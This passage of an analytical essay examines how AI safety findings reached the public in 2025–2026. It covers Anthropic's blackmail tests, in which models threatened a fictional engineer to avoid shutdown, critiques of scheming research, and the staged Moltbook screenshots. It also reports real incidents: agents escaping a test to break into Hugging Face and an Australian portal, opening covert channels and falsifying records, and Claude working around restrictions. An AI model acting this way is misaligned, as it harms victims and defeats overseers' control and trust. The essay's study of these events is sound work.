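However, Stenberg (2026) later announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one "rather significant flaw". By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 from all sources that year. Some of these may have been in code written after the scan, but probably not all. The list in May therefore seems to have been short partly because the scan missed vulnerabilities and partly because curl's code was clean.

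In November curl also partly answered Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a batch of 45 alleged vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs, using a model it doesn't name. The curl team accepted five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were genuine bugs but not security problems, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified something that needed fixing, but 89% were wrong to claim a vulnerability. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% looks somewhat worse than it would have in the spring.

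AISI's verdict has held up best of those given in April. AISI described a real advance in carrying out attacks and made no claims about well-defended networks. Schneier and Lie were right to ask for more data. Outside researchers have gradually gained better access, and since 6 October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply to use a later version, Mythos 5.1.

### Whom the public trusts

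When Anthropic surveyed about 52,000 Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish such an unflattering figure unless it was accurate. CNN's poll also found low trust in AI companies.

A smaller poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), surveyed 1,690 adults in June, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, which is reasonable for people who had never seen the model or its test results.

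People were much surer when asked about rules instead of a particular dispute. In the same poll, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety tests. AISI's evaluation was close to what they wanted, but the law did not require it and AISI depended on Anthropic for access. A preference for independent experts would not have settled the matter in April, because Schneier and AISI were both independent of Anthropic, and people still had to work out which of them had tested the model.

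## The Claude blackmail test: how a laboratory finding reached the public

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer at a fictional company during a safety test. Few people doubted that the model had written the threats, whereas with Mythos, readers later had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. Readers of the blackmail story disagreed about what the result meant, and many had seen only a headline or a short video.

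### The two tests

Anthropic described the first test in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and known risks. Claude could read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the passage Willison quotes, the researchers also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

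Green explains in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* that the researchers had deliberately limited the model to accepting its replacement or using what it knew about the affair. The system card reported that Claude strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, when a scenario allowed them.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes from a version in which the model was assigned to serve American interests and the firm's new leaders had other priorities. A colleague had already argued against the shutdown without success, and the chief executive had approved it, so the model had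 hardly anyone left to persuade.

Green gives these rates of blackmail for six of the models:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0%, or 12% after a small change to the scenario |

When the researchers told the models not to do such things, Claude's rate fell from 96% to 37%.

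Anthropic was open about how artificial the test was. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the company's account, which describes "artificial scenarios designed to stress-test AI boundaries". Anthropic thought it unlikely that any of the exact scenarios would occur in the real world, and it knew of no real case of an AI system acting against its users in this way.

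### What the headlines and the clip kept

Early news reports usually mentioned that the test was fictional, but not always in the headline. Fortune's headline on 23 May 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), added only that this was to avoid being shut down, but the summary underneath called it "a fictional test". Axios reported in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) that the emails were fictional. PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, added "in 84% of rollouts", though few readers would know that a rollout is a run of a test. The article warned that the figure needed context.

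The story returned in February 2026, when the campaign group ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at the Sydney Dialogue conference. The clip got 3.7 million views on X, according to Green. In it, McGregor says that Claude "has extreme reactions" if it is told it will be shut off, and that it could blackmail the engineer if it had the opportunity. The host asks whether it was also ready to kill someone. She says yes, and calls this a massive concern.

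Fortune and Axios reported the findings within a day of publication, though Green thinks they might have stayed among specialists without this clip because Anthropic had put them in a 120-page technical document. The clip reached more people partly because it was simpler. It kept the blackmail and the authority of a company official, but left out the fictional emails and the lack of other options. It also combined blackmail and murder, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists as separate scenarios in the 2025 research.

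Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* restored the context by explaining that the results came from controlled experiments, not normal use. NDTV lost more of the context. It mentioned a simulation, but called the nine-month-old findings a "startling new revelation" and wrote that Claude had been "planning the murder of an engineer". Anthropic shares the blame with journalists, because McGregor described the model's "extreme reactions" as if they were its usual response to a shutdown.

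Figures also changed meaning as the story spread. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The figure came from a single scenario, in which one model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Someone who reads "96% of tested scenarios" will reasonably conclude that the model misbehaves in almost any situation.

### From 96% in a scenario to a rate in ordinary use

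Let q be the share of ordinary sessions that closely resemble the test, and let u be the rate of blackmail in all other sessions. If Claude Opus 4 acts in real life as it did in the test, its overall rate of blackmail is

0.96 × q + u × (1 − q)

The test measured only the 0.96. Suppose that u is zero and that a real session resembles the test only when four conditions hold. With invented numbers, say that an AI system can send emails unsupervised in 1 session in 10. It receives information that someone plans to shut it down in 1 in 10,000 of those sessions, also finds a damaging secret about that person in 1 in 1,000 of those, and has no legitimate way to object in 1 in 10 of those that remain. Multiplying these gives a q of one in a billion. With ten million sessions a day and a blackmail rate of 0.96 when all four conditions hold, the model would blackmail somebody about once every 104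 days.

If news of a shutdown and damaging secrets were each ten times as common, the same model would blackmail somebody about once a day. We can't tell from the test which of these answers is right, because the researchers designed the situation instead of sampling it from real use. Even a tiny rate may matter for a product with a great many users.

### Two ways to misread the result

"AI blackmails people" implies that AI systems do this regularly and that the victims are real. The 2025 tests, which used fictional victims, showed only that a model that normally refuses harmful requests can choose blackmail without being asked when it has a goal, access to email and few other options. This happened in most runs and in models from several companies. For a business that wanted to give an AI system access to its email, the 37% blackmail rate under a written ban was perhaps the more useful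 number, because it meant that such a ban was not a reliable safeguard.

The opposite misreading is to dismiss the test as meaningless because it was staged. One sceptic compared it to putting a gun in a room and then acting shocked when the robot fires it. The scenario did not force the result. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in the original version, and Claude blackmailed much less often when the researchers had forbidden it. A staged test can also refute the claim that a model's safety training prevents this kind of behaviour.

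A subtler objection is that the models recognised a piece of fiction and played along. There is some evidence against this. Green reports that when the researchers asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic later concluded that fiction did contribute to the misbehaviour.

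People who suspected a publicity stunt found support in March 2026, when Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team. The team member had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". This aim explains why the researchers chose an affair and a threat instead of something duller. It is also a reason to be careful about treating the scenario as typical, but, as with the warning about Mythos, the result could still be true even though it makes a good story.

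### "Lessons from a Chimp"

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They examine claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that conflict with what people want. They compare the studies behind these claims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

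The ape research began with great excitement. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have invented a new phrase. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla called Koko over 1,000 signs and referred to herself as Koko's mother. The researchers wrote down the most impressive moments and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

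Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who hoped to prove that apes could use language, then documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed the trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Decades earlier, a horse named Clever Hans had similarly fooled crowds into thinking it could do arithmetic by responding to its trainer's breathing. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange, so perhaps he had learned to keep signing until he got it. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for ape-language research collapsed.

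Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming:

- **Reliance on anecdote.** A well-known story has GPT-4 pretending to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities. It is also what one would expect if models simply follow instructions.
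- **Weak theory.** The field has no agreed account of what would count as scheming, so a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.
- **Human-like description.** One paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times. A language model can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed anything about how he behaves at home.

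They discuss the blackmail test mainly as an example of weak theory. The scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result reveals little about how the model would behave in a less contrived situation. They want better evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously, and they do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They praise another Anthropic study for its well-chosen control.

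The June study reported rates for 16 models, so "anecdotal" doesn't describe it well. The objection that the situations were contrived is harder to answer. Repeating a scenario many times gives a more precise rate for that scenario, but it doesn't show what would happen in other situations.

### When a test needs controls

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher involved in the blackmail study, welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. But he argued that the need for controls depends on what a test is for. Controls are essential if researchers want to know how often a model would misbehave in practice, because it is trivial to get a model to do almost anything by telling it to. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something, if chance can't explain the result.

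Hubinger put the blackmail study in a third group, red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its faults. They try to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its rules", and he thinks controls matter less for that because any real violation refutes the claim. He also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic had merely "admitted" in supplementary material that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic's main account does call the scenarios artificial.

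His argument works for the existence claim. Even that claim needs one comparison, because if the set-up amounted to an order to blackmail, the test would show obedience rather than a choice. The runs in which the researchers banned such behaviour largely resolve that concern. But his argument also means that the 96% figure does not estimate how Claude behaves in practice, and most people who saw it had no way to know this. Researchers need such percentages to compare models or remedies, but a sentence about the options left to the model would have been more informative for the public.

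Hubinger agreed least with the complaint about human-like language. He argued that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe what the character believes and wants, since users mostly deal with that character. He also thought that avoiding such words would make papers much harder for lay readers to understand.

### Does human-like wording mislead readers?

Hou and colleagues tested whether this kind of wording changes people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and their results cover the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. Each text came in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the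 mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. When the researchers combined the results for both kinds of system, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

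Another 97 participants read three texts about the dangers of AI, one of which was Anthropic's account of the blackmail study. Afterwards they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. The result on safety testing was about 37 times as probable if people's views had changed as if they had not. But this result is less secure than the ratio makes it look, because the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading and always came in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions themselves.

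Three of the other measures favoured no change and eight were inconclusive, including the one on whether people might lose control of AI, although that was a main theme of the reading. But participants started to describe chatbots in more human-like terms, even though the wording experiment gave little sign that human-like language causes this.

Replacing "Claude decided" with "the system produced" is therefore unlikely to improve public understanding much on its own. Hou and colleagues tested this kind of change only in neutral texts and over a single session, so they could have missed an effect that builds slowly or occurs only with frightening stories. The experiment also does not address Summerfield and colleagues' concern that words like "decided" lead researchers to claim more than their data support.

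Caveats may not reassure readers much either. The extract from Anthropic's account told participants that the scenarios were artificial, and the reading test included a question about it. Participants still viewed AI more negatively afterwards, though any of the three texts could have caused that. This need not be a mistake, because the blackmail study is worrying even when correctly understood. A writer therefore can't judge whether readers have understood a safety finding by how alarmed they are. It would be better to ask them whether the victim was real and what else the model could have done.

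### The behaviour disappears from the test

In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero for blackmail in its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues explain the original behaviour mainly by a gap in training. Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools such as email. In the Summit Bridge scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI character would in the texts it had learned from, many of them science fiction.

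Several experiments partly support the sceptics' view that the model was acting out a story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that Anthropic had trained. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. But the sceptics were wrong to think that acting out a story made the behaviour harmless, because a threatening email does the same damage even if the model wrote it as fiction.

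Other experiments showed that a good score can mislead. Training the model on examples of refusals in very similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which people asked for advice about their own moral dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved the model's behaviour in other tests.

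Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test, so their good results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Later models' training data may also have included text about the test. Kutasov and colleagues call the zero blackmail rate "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Both that rate and the earlier 96% apply to a few scenarios that researchers wrote.

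The news coverage was mostly about science fiction. Anthropic had encouraged this with a post on X that traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*). That sentence gave only half of the explanation. It left out that Anthropic's own training had not prepared Claude for work with tools, which reflects less well on the company.

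GB News ran the story as *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026), although the article went on to say that the company was fictional. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) was more careful and called the company, the executive and the affair "fictional" in its opening lines. Leistner passed on the news that later models "never" blackmailed anyone any more, which might suggest that earlier ones had blackmailed real people.

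That July, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models and found some, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. They warn readers not to rank the models by these results, because they searched for scenarios that produce failures and ran each one only 20 times per model. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time in that scenario, according to the method they use to calculate margins of error.

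One of the new cases involved Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on blackmail. Working as a company assistant called Atlas, it found signs that a new model had failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it he had decided to go ahead anyway. Claude then helped a junior employee leak the evidence. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) took its title from Lynch's comment on the case. It also quoted the head of another AI company, who said researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. According to the full headline, Claude had disobeyed the chief executive "in simulations", the kind of detail that Fortune's headline had left out in May 2025.

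## Reports of AI agents out of control: invented in February 2026, real by summer

The blackmail test used a fictional company, engineer and affair, so it left open whether an AI system would do anything similar in a situation nobody had scripted. During 2026 the public heard two sets of alarming reports about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The two sets would have been hard to tell apart from the headlines alone. In February, agents on a website called Moltbook seemed to be conspiring against humanity, but people had faked or staged several of the most famous examples. That summer, agents really did break into other organisations' systems.

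### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site, much like Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and asking for channels that humans couldn't read. The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall" (quoted in Reason, 2026).

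Some people who knew the technology well were impressed too. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed moment when AI starts to improve beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and shared a post that asked for private spaces. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written that post. Karpathy's expertise in how language models work doesn't help much in telling whether a human or a bot wrote a post.

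Harlan Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and said the third showed "a post that doesn't exist", according to a statement reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI uprising*. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Real plotting by AI agents would have helped MIRI's case, so he had no obvious motive to debunk the screenshots.

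His finding covers only three screenshots, which he chose because they were popular, so it can't show how much of Moltbook was fake. A link to a marketer also doesn't prove that the marketer wrote the words, since an agent may have written them after a hint from its owner. But these screenshots were much of the evidence the public had seen. Once their origin was known, they gave no reason to believe agents were seeking secrecy on their own.

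Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site also had no way to check whether a post came from an AI. One person can run 88 genuine agents, so this ratio doesn't prove that humans wrote the posts, but it does mean that Moltbook was not a crowd of 1.5 million programs that had independently arrived at the same ideas. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

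### Telling a person from a program

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of the activity was human. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give zero, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a result above 1. Li took results above 1 as a sign of human involvement and results below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself.

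Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to measure, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify.

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three out of six cases is too few to support "overwhelmingly". Irregular timing is also only indirect evidence of a human, because a program may post irregularly when its computer crashes. Still, Li and Stewart used quite different methods and their results agree.

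Even the genuine posts were weak evidence of a plot, because the models may have been imitating science fiction, as in the blackmail test. Kahn (2026) points out in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that the models had also learned from Reddit, where people often ask to talk in private. Kahn interviewed Dhruv Batra, who had seen a similar panic in 2017. Batra's team at Facebook had trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The researchers only changed the settings, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented their own language.

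Moltbook was dangerous for less dramatic reasons than an uprising. Its database exposed private messages and the keys that controlled the agents, and one analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions intended to hijack any agent that read them. Many of these agents had access to their owners' email and files. People who concluded that agents were harmless because the uprising was fake were therefore also wrong.

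### What OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Other incidents became public later. In June, an OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that wasn't particularly high. "This AI agent scaled the fence", he said in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and he was concerned that nobody had asked it to.

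On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

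It is well established that such incidents have happened, but they are weaker evidence of how the products people use behave. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals for the hacking test, and the agent in the Australian case also lacked the safeguards of public models. OpenAI argues in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but those safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, which had no say in which ones OpenAI switched on.

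### A victim, an admission and an outside investigation

The public first heard about the July break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but named no AI company. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted by DW.

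An admission by OpenAI alone would have been open to the same suspicion as Anthropic's warning about Mythos. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", so its apology also advertised its product. But Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so Hugging Face couldn't have been repeating OpenAI's story. It also had little reason to invent a break-in, because it depends on its customers' trust. On Moltbook, there was no victim to ask, and the alleged plotters belonged to anonymous accounts.

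OpenAI then let outsiders examine the records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

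The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates METR could cover, excluded earlier incidents and the company's own response, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR was free to say whether the removals mattered, and it said they did not, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

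There was too much evidence for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. These problems make the exact counts uncertain but hardly affect the main finding, which Hugging Face's own records support.

METR confirmed part of OpenAI's account but disagreed about why the agents broke in. OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat more generally. This disagreement is some evidence that OpenAI did not completely control the investigation.

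METR found that about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages without permission. Five months earlier, marketers on Moltbook had promoted the idea of agents with private channels. The agents at OpenAI were trying to cheat on a test, and METR did not describe any plan against humanity. The February screenshots were still fake, although that was never evidence that agents could not communicate this way.

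### How one layman reasoned about it

By September, people were arguing about whether the warnings over "rogue agents" were sincere. Josh Marshall, who founded the American political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the dispute there on 15 September in *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*. He calls himself a neophyte on the subject and starts from the view that several rival explanations for the alarm are all true, "at least to some degree".

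One explanation is that a controlled slowdown would protect the lead of the biggest AI companies and let them earn money from ordinary products instead of spending it on risky research just before they sell shares to the public. Another is the culture of the AI world, much of which Marshall thinks is influenced by a "rationalist" subculture that spends its time imagining how humanity might die out. He adds that many people raising the alarm know little about life outside computing, or about the sciences that have long studied intelligence and awareness.

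None of this inspires confidence, he writes, but he doesn't think it justifies dismissing the danger. It bothers him that even the smartest people in the field describe AI agents as if they were human, so when he reads them he asks what the programs did instead of what they wanted or what their strategy was. Reading this way, he still finds that agents "frequently do things the scientists/programmers cannot predict", including things they should not do.

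He then offers his own explanation, comparing instructions to a contract. A lawyer tries to cover every eventuality, but someone can still follow the letter of the contract and not its spirit. Similarly, a researcher tells an agent to solve a problem, and the best solution turns out to be one the researcher neither foresaw nor forbade.

Marshall was right to separate people's motives from the question of whether they are correct. But calling his explanations "partly true" is not enough, because they predict different things and the incidents can test them. If companies publicised rogue agents for profit, OpenAI should have announced the Australian breach loudly. Instead it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The profit motive explains the grand language in OpenAI's July statement better than it explains the incidents. The subculture theory doesn't easily explain Stewart, who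 debunked the Moltbook panic while on the staff of MIRI, which is about as close to the centre of that subculture as an organisation can be.

His filter works surprisingly well on both sets of reports. It reduces the Moltbook claim that "bots are plotting humanity's downfall" to "some text appeared on a website", which is not very frightening even if a bot wrote it. A reader could have applied the filter in February, without waiting for Stewart or Wiz. The Hugging Face claim that "rogue AI attacks a company" becomes "programs entered a company's systems without permission", which is still serious.

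But the filter can't detect a lie. A fabricated report that an agent had emptied a bank account would pass because it describes an action. Readers also need to ask who made the report, who was harmed and whether they confirm it.

Marshall's rule can also discard too much. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it lay outside their assigned task. Marshall's comparison with a contract fails here, because a clever lawyer stays within the letter of the agreement, while these agents crossed a limit they had stated themselves. Better instructions might be enough if agents only exploit gaps in them, but if agents recognise a limit and cross it, developers also need to change how the agents behave or make the limit impossible to cross. What a model writes may not reveal the real cause of its behaviour, but writing it is also something the program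 did, so a careful version of Marshall's rule would keep it as evidence.

The weakest word in Marshall's conclusion is "frequently", because he had no figures for how often agents do things their developers did not intend. The public incidents prove only that this sometimes happens. More evidence that it does soon emerged. On the day he published, staff at Services Australia were confirming the flaw that OpenAI's agent had used in a breach that became public nine days later.

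### What the public concluded

Three American polls from that autumn asked about the danger in different words: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll and date of publication | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, 18 September | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
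| Quinnipiac, 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Whether they are more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
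| AP-NORC, 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

People could be among the 73% concerned about human survival without expecting AI to wipe out humanity. The question was about something that "could potentially" happen, and a person who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably be very concerned. The comparison between humans and agents is more informative because respondents had to choose one. Even after a summer of news about agents, more of them feared what other people would do with AI than feared the agents themselves.

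Most people also did not want to end AI development. CBS reported that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose to slow development and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The second group wanted a conditional pause, so the two polls may be closer than they seem from CBS's headline.

The polls can't show whether the incidents frightened people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, six days before CBS published its results. On 23 September the heads of several AI companies pleaded with the United Nations to regulate the technology. People were also worried about jobs. CBS's respondents cannot have been reacting to the Australian breach, because CBS published their answers before the government disclosed it. None of the questions in the table covered what people had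 heard, so someone who worried about autonomous agents may have been thinking of Hugging Face, a Moltbook screenshot they still believed, or a film.

Quinnipiac had also asked about AI's harm and good in daily life in a poll published on 30 March, after Moltbook but before the summer's incidents. The answers hardly changed over the next six months, which is some evidence against a large shift in people's general view of AI. The incidents may still have had an effect. Good news about AI may have offset it, and people can start to fear rogue agents without expecting one to disrupt their own day.

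To find out what changes people's minds, Kestin and Soares questioned the same people before and after a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections and questions for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

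In surveys before and after, people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies developed it largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

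Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a pattern. The researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when some people may have realised how little they had known.

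The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and at least half of them started with an estimate of 40% or higher. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The before-and-after comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees, including anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them. The speaker was one of the study's two authors. People who have just heard a talk may also give the answer it seemed to call for, even anonymously.

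The study is better evidence of cause than the polls, since little else could have changed these people's minds in an hour. But they were responding to an argument and a discussion, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The study therefore shows that one such event can shift newcomers who are willing to listen, but not how the wider public responded to real incidents or whether the Harvard newcomers ended up closer to the truth.

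### How long the companies took to tell anyone

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts released to parliament to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
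| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email, almost 36 hours later. |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and several security bodies have learned of it. |

OpenAI took 83 days to send the email. For up to 54 of those days, nobody there had noticed the breach, which was a failure of monitoring, and Australia's own agencies had missed it too. For the next 29 days, OpenAI had the breach on record but did not tell the victim, which is harder to excuse. The flaw went unreported for all 83 days, so anyone else who found it could have used it. The government was partly at fault for the last nine days, while the news made its way through Canberra, though a call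 to a named official would probably have shortened them.

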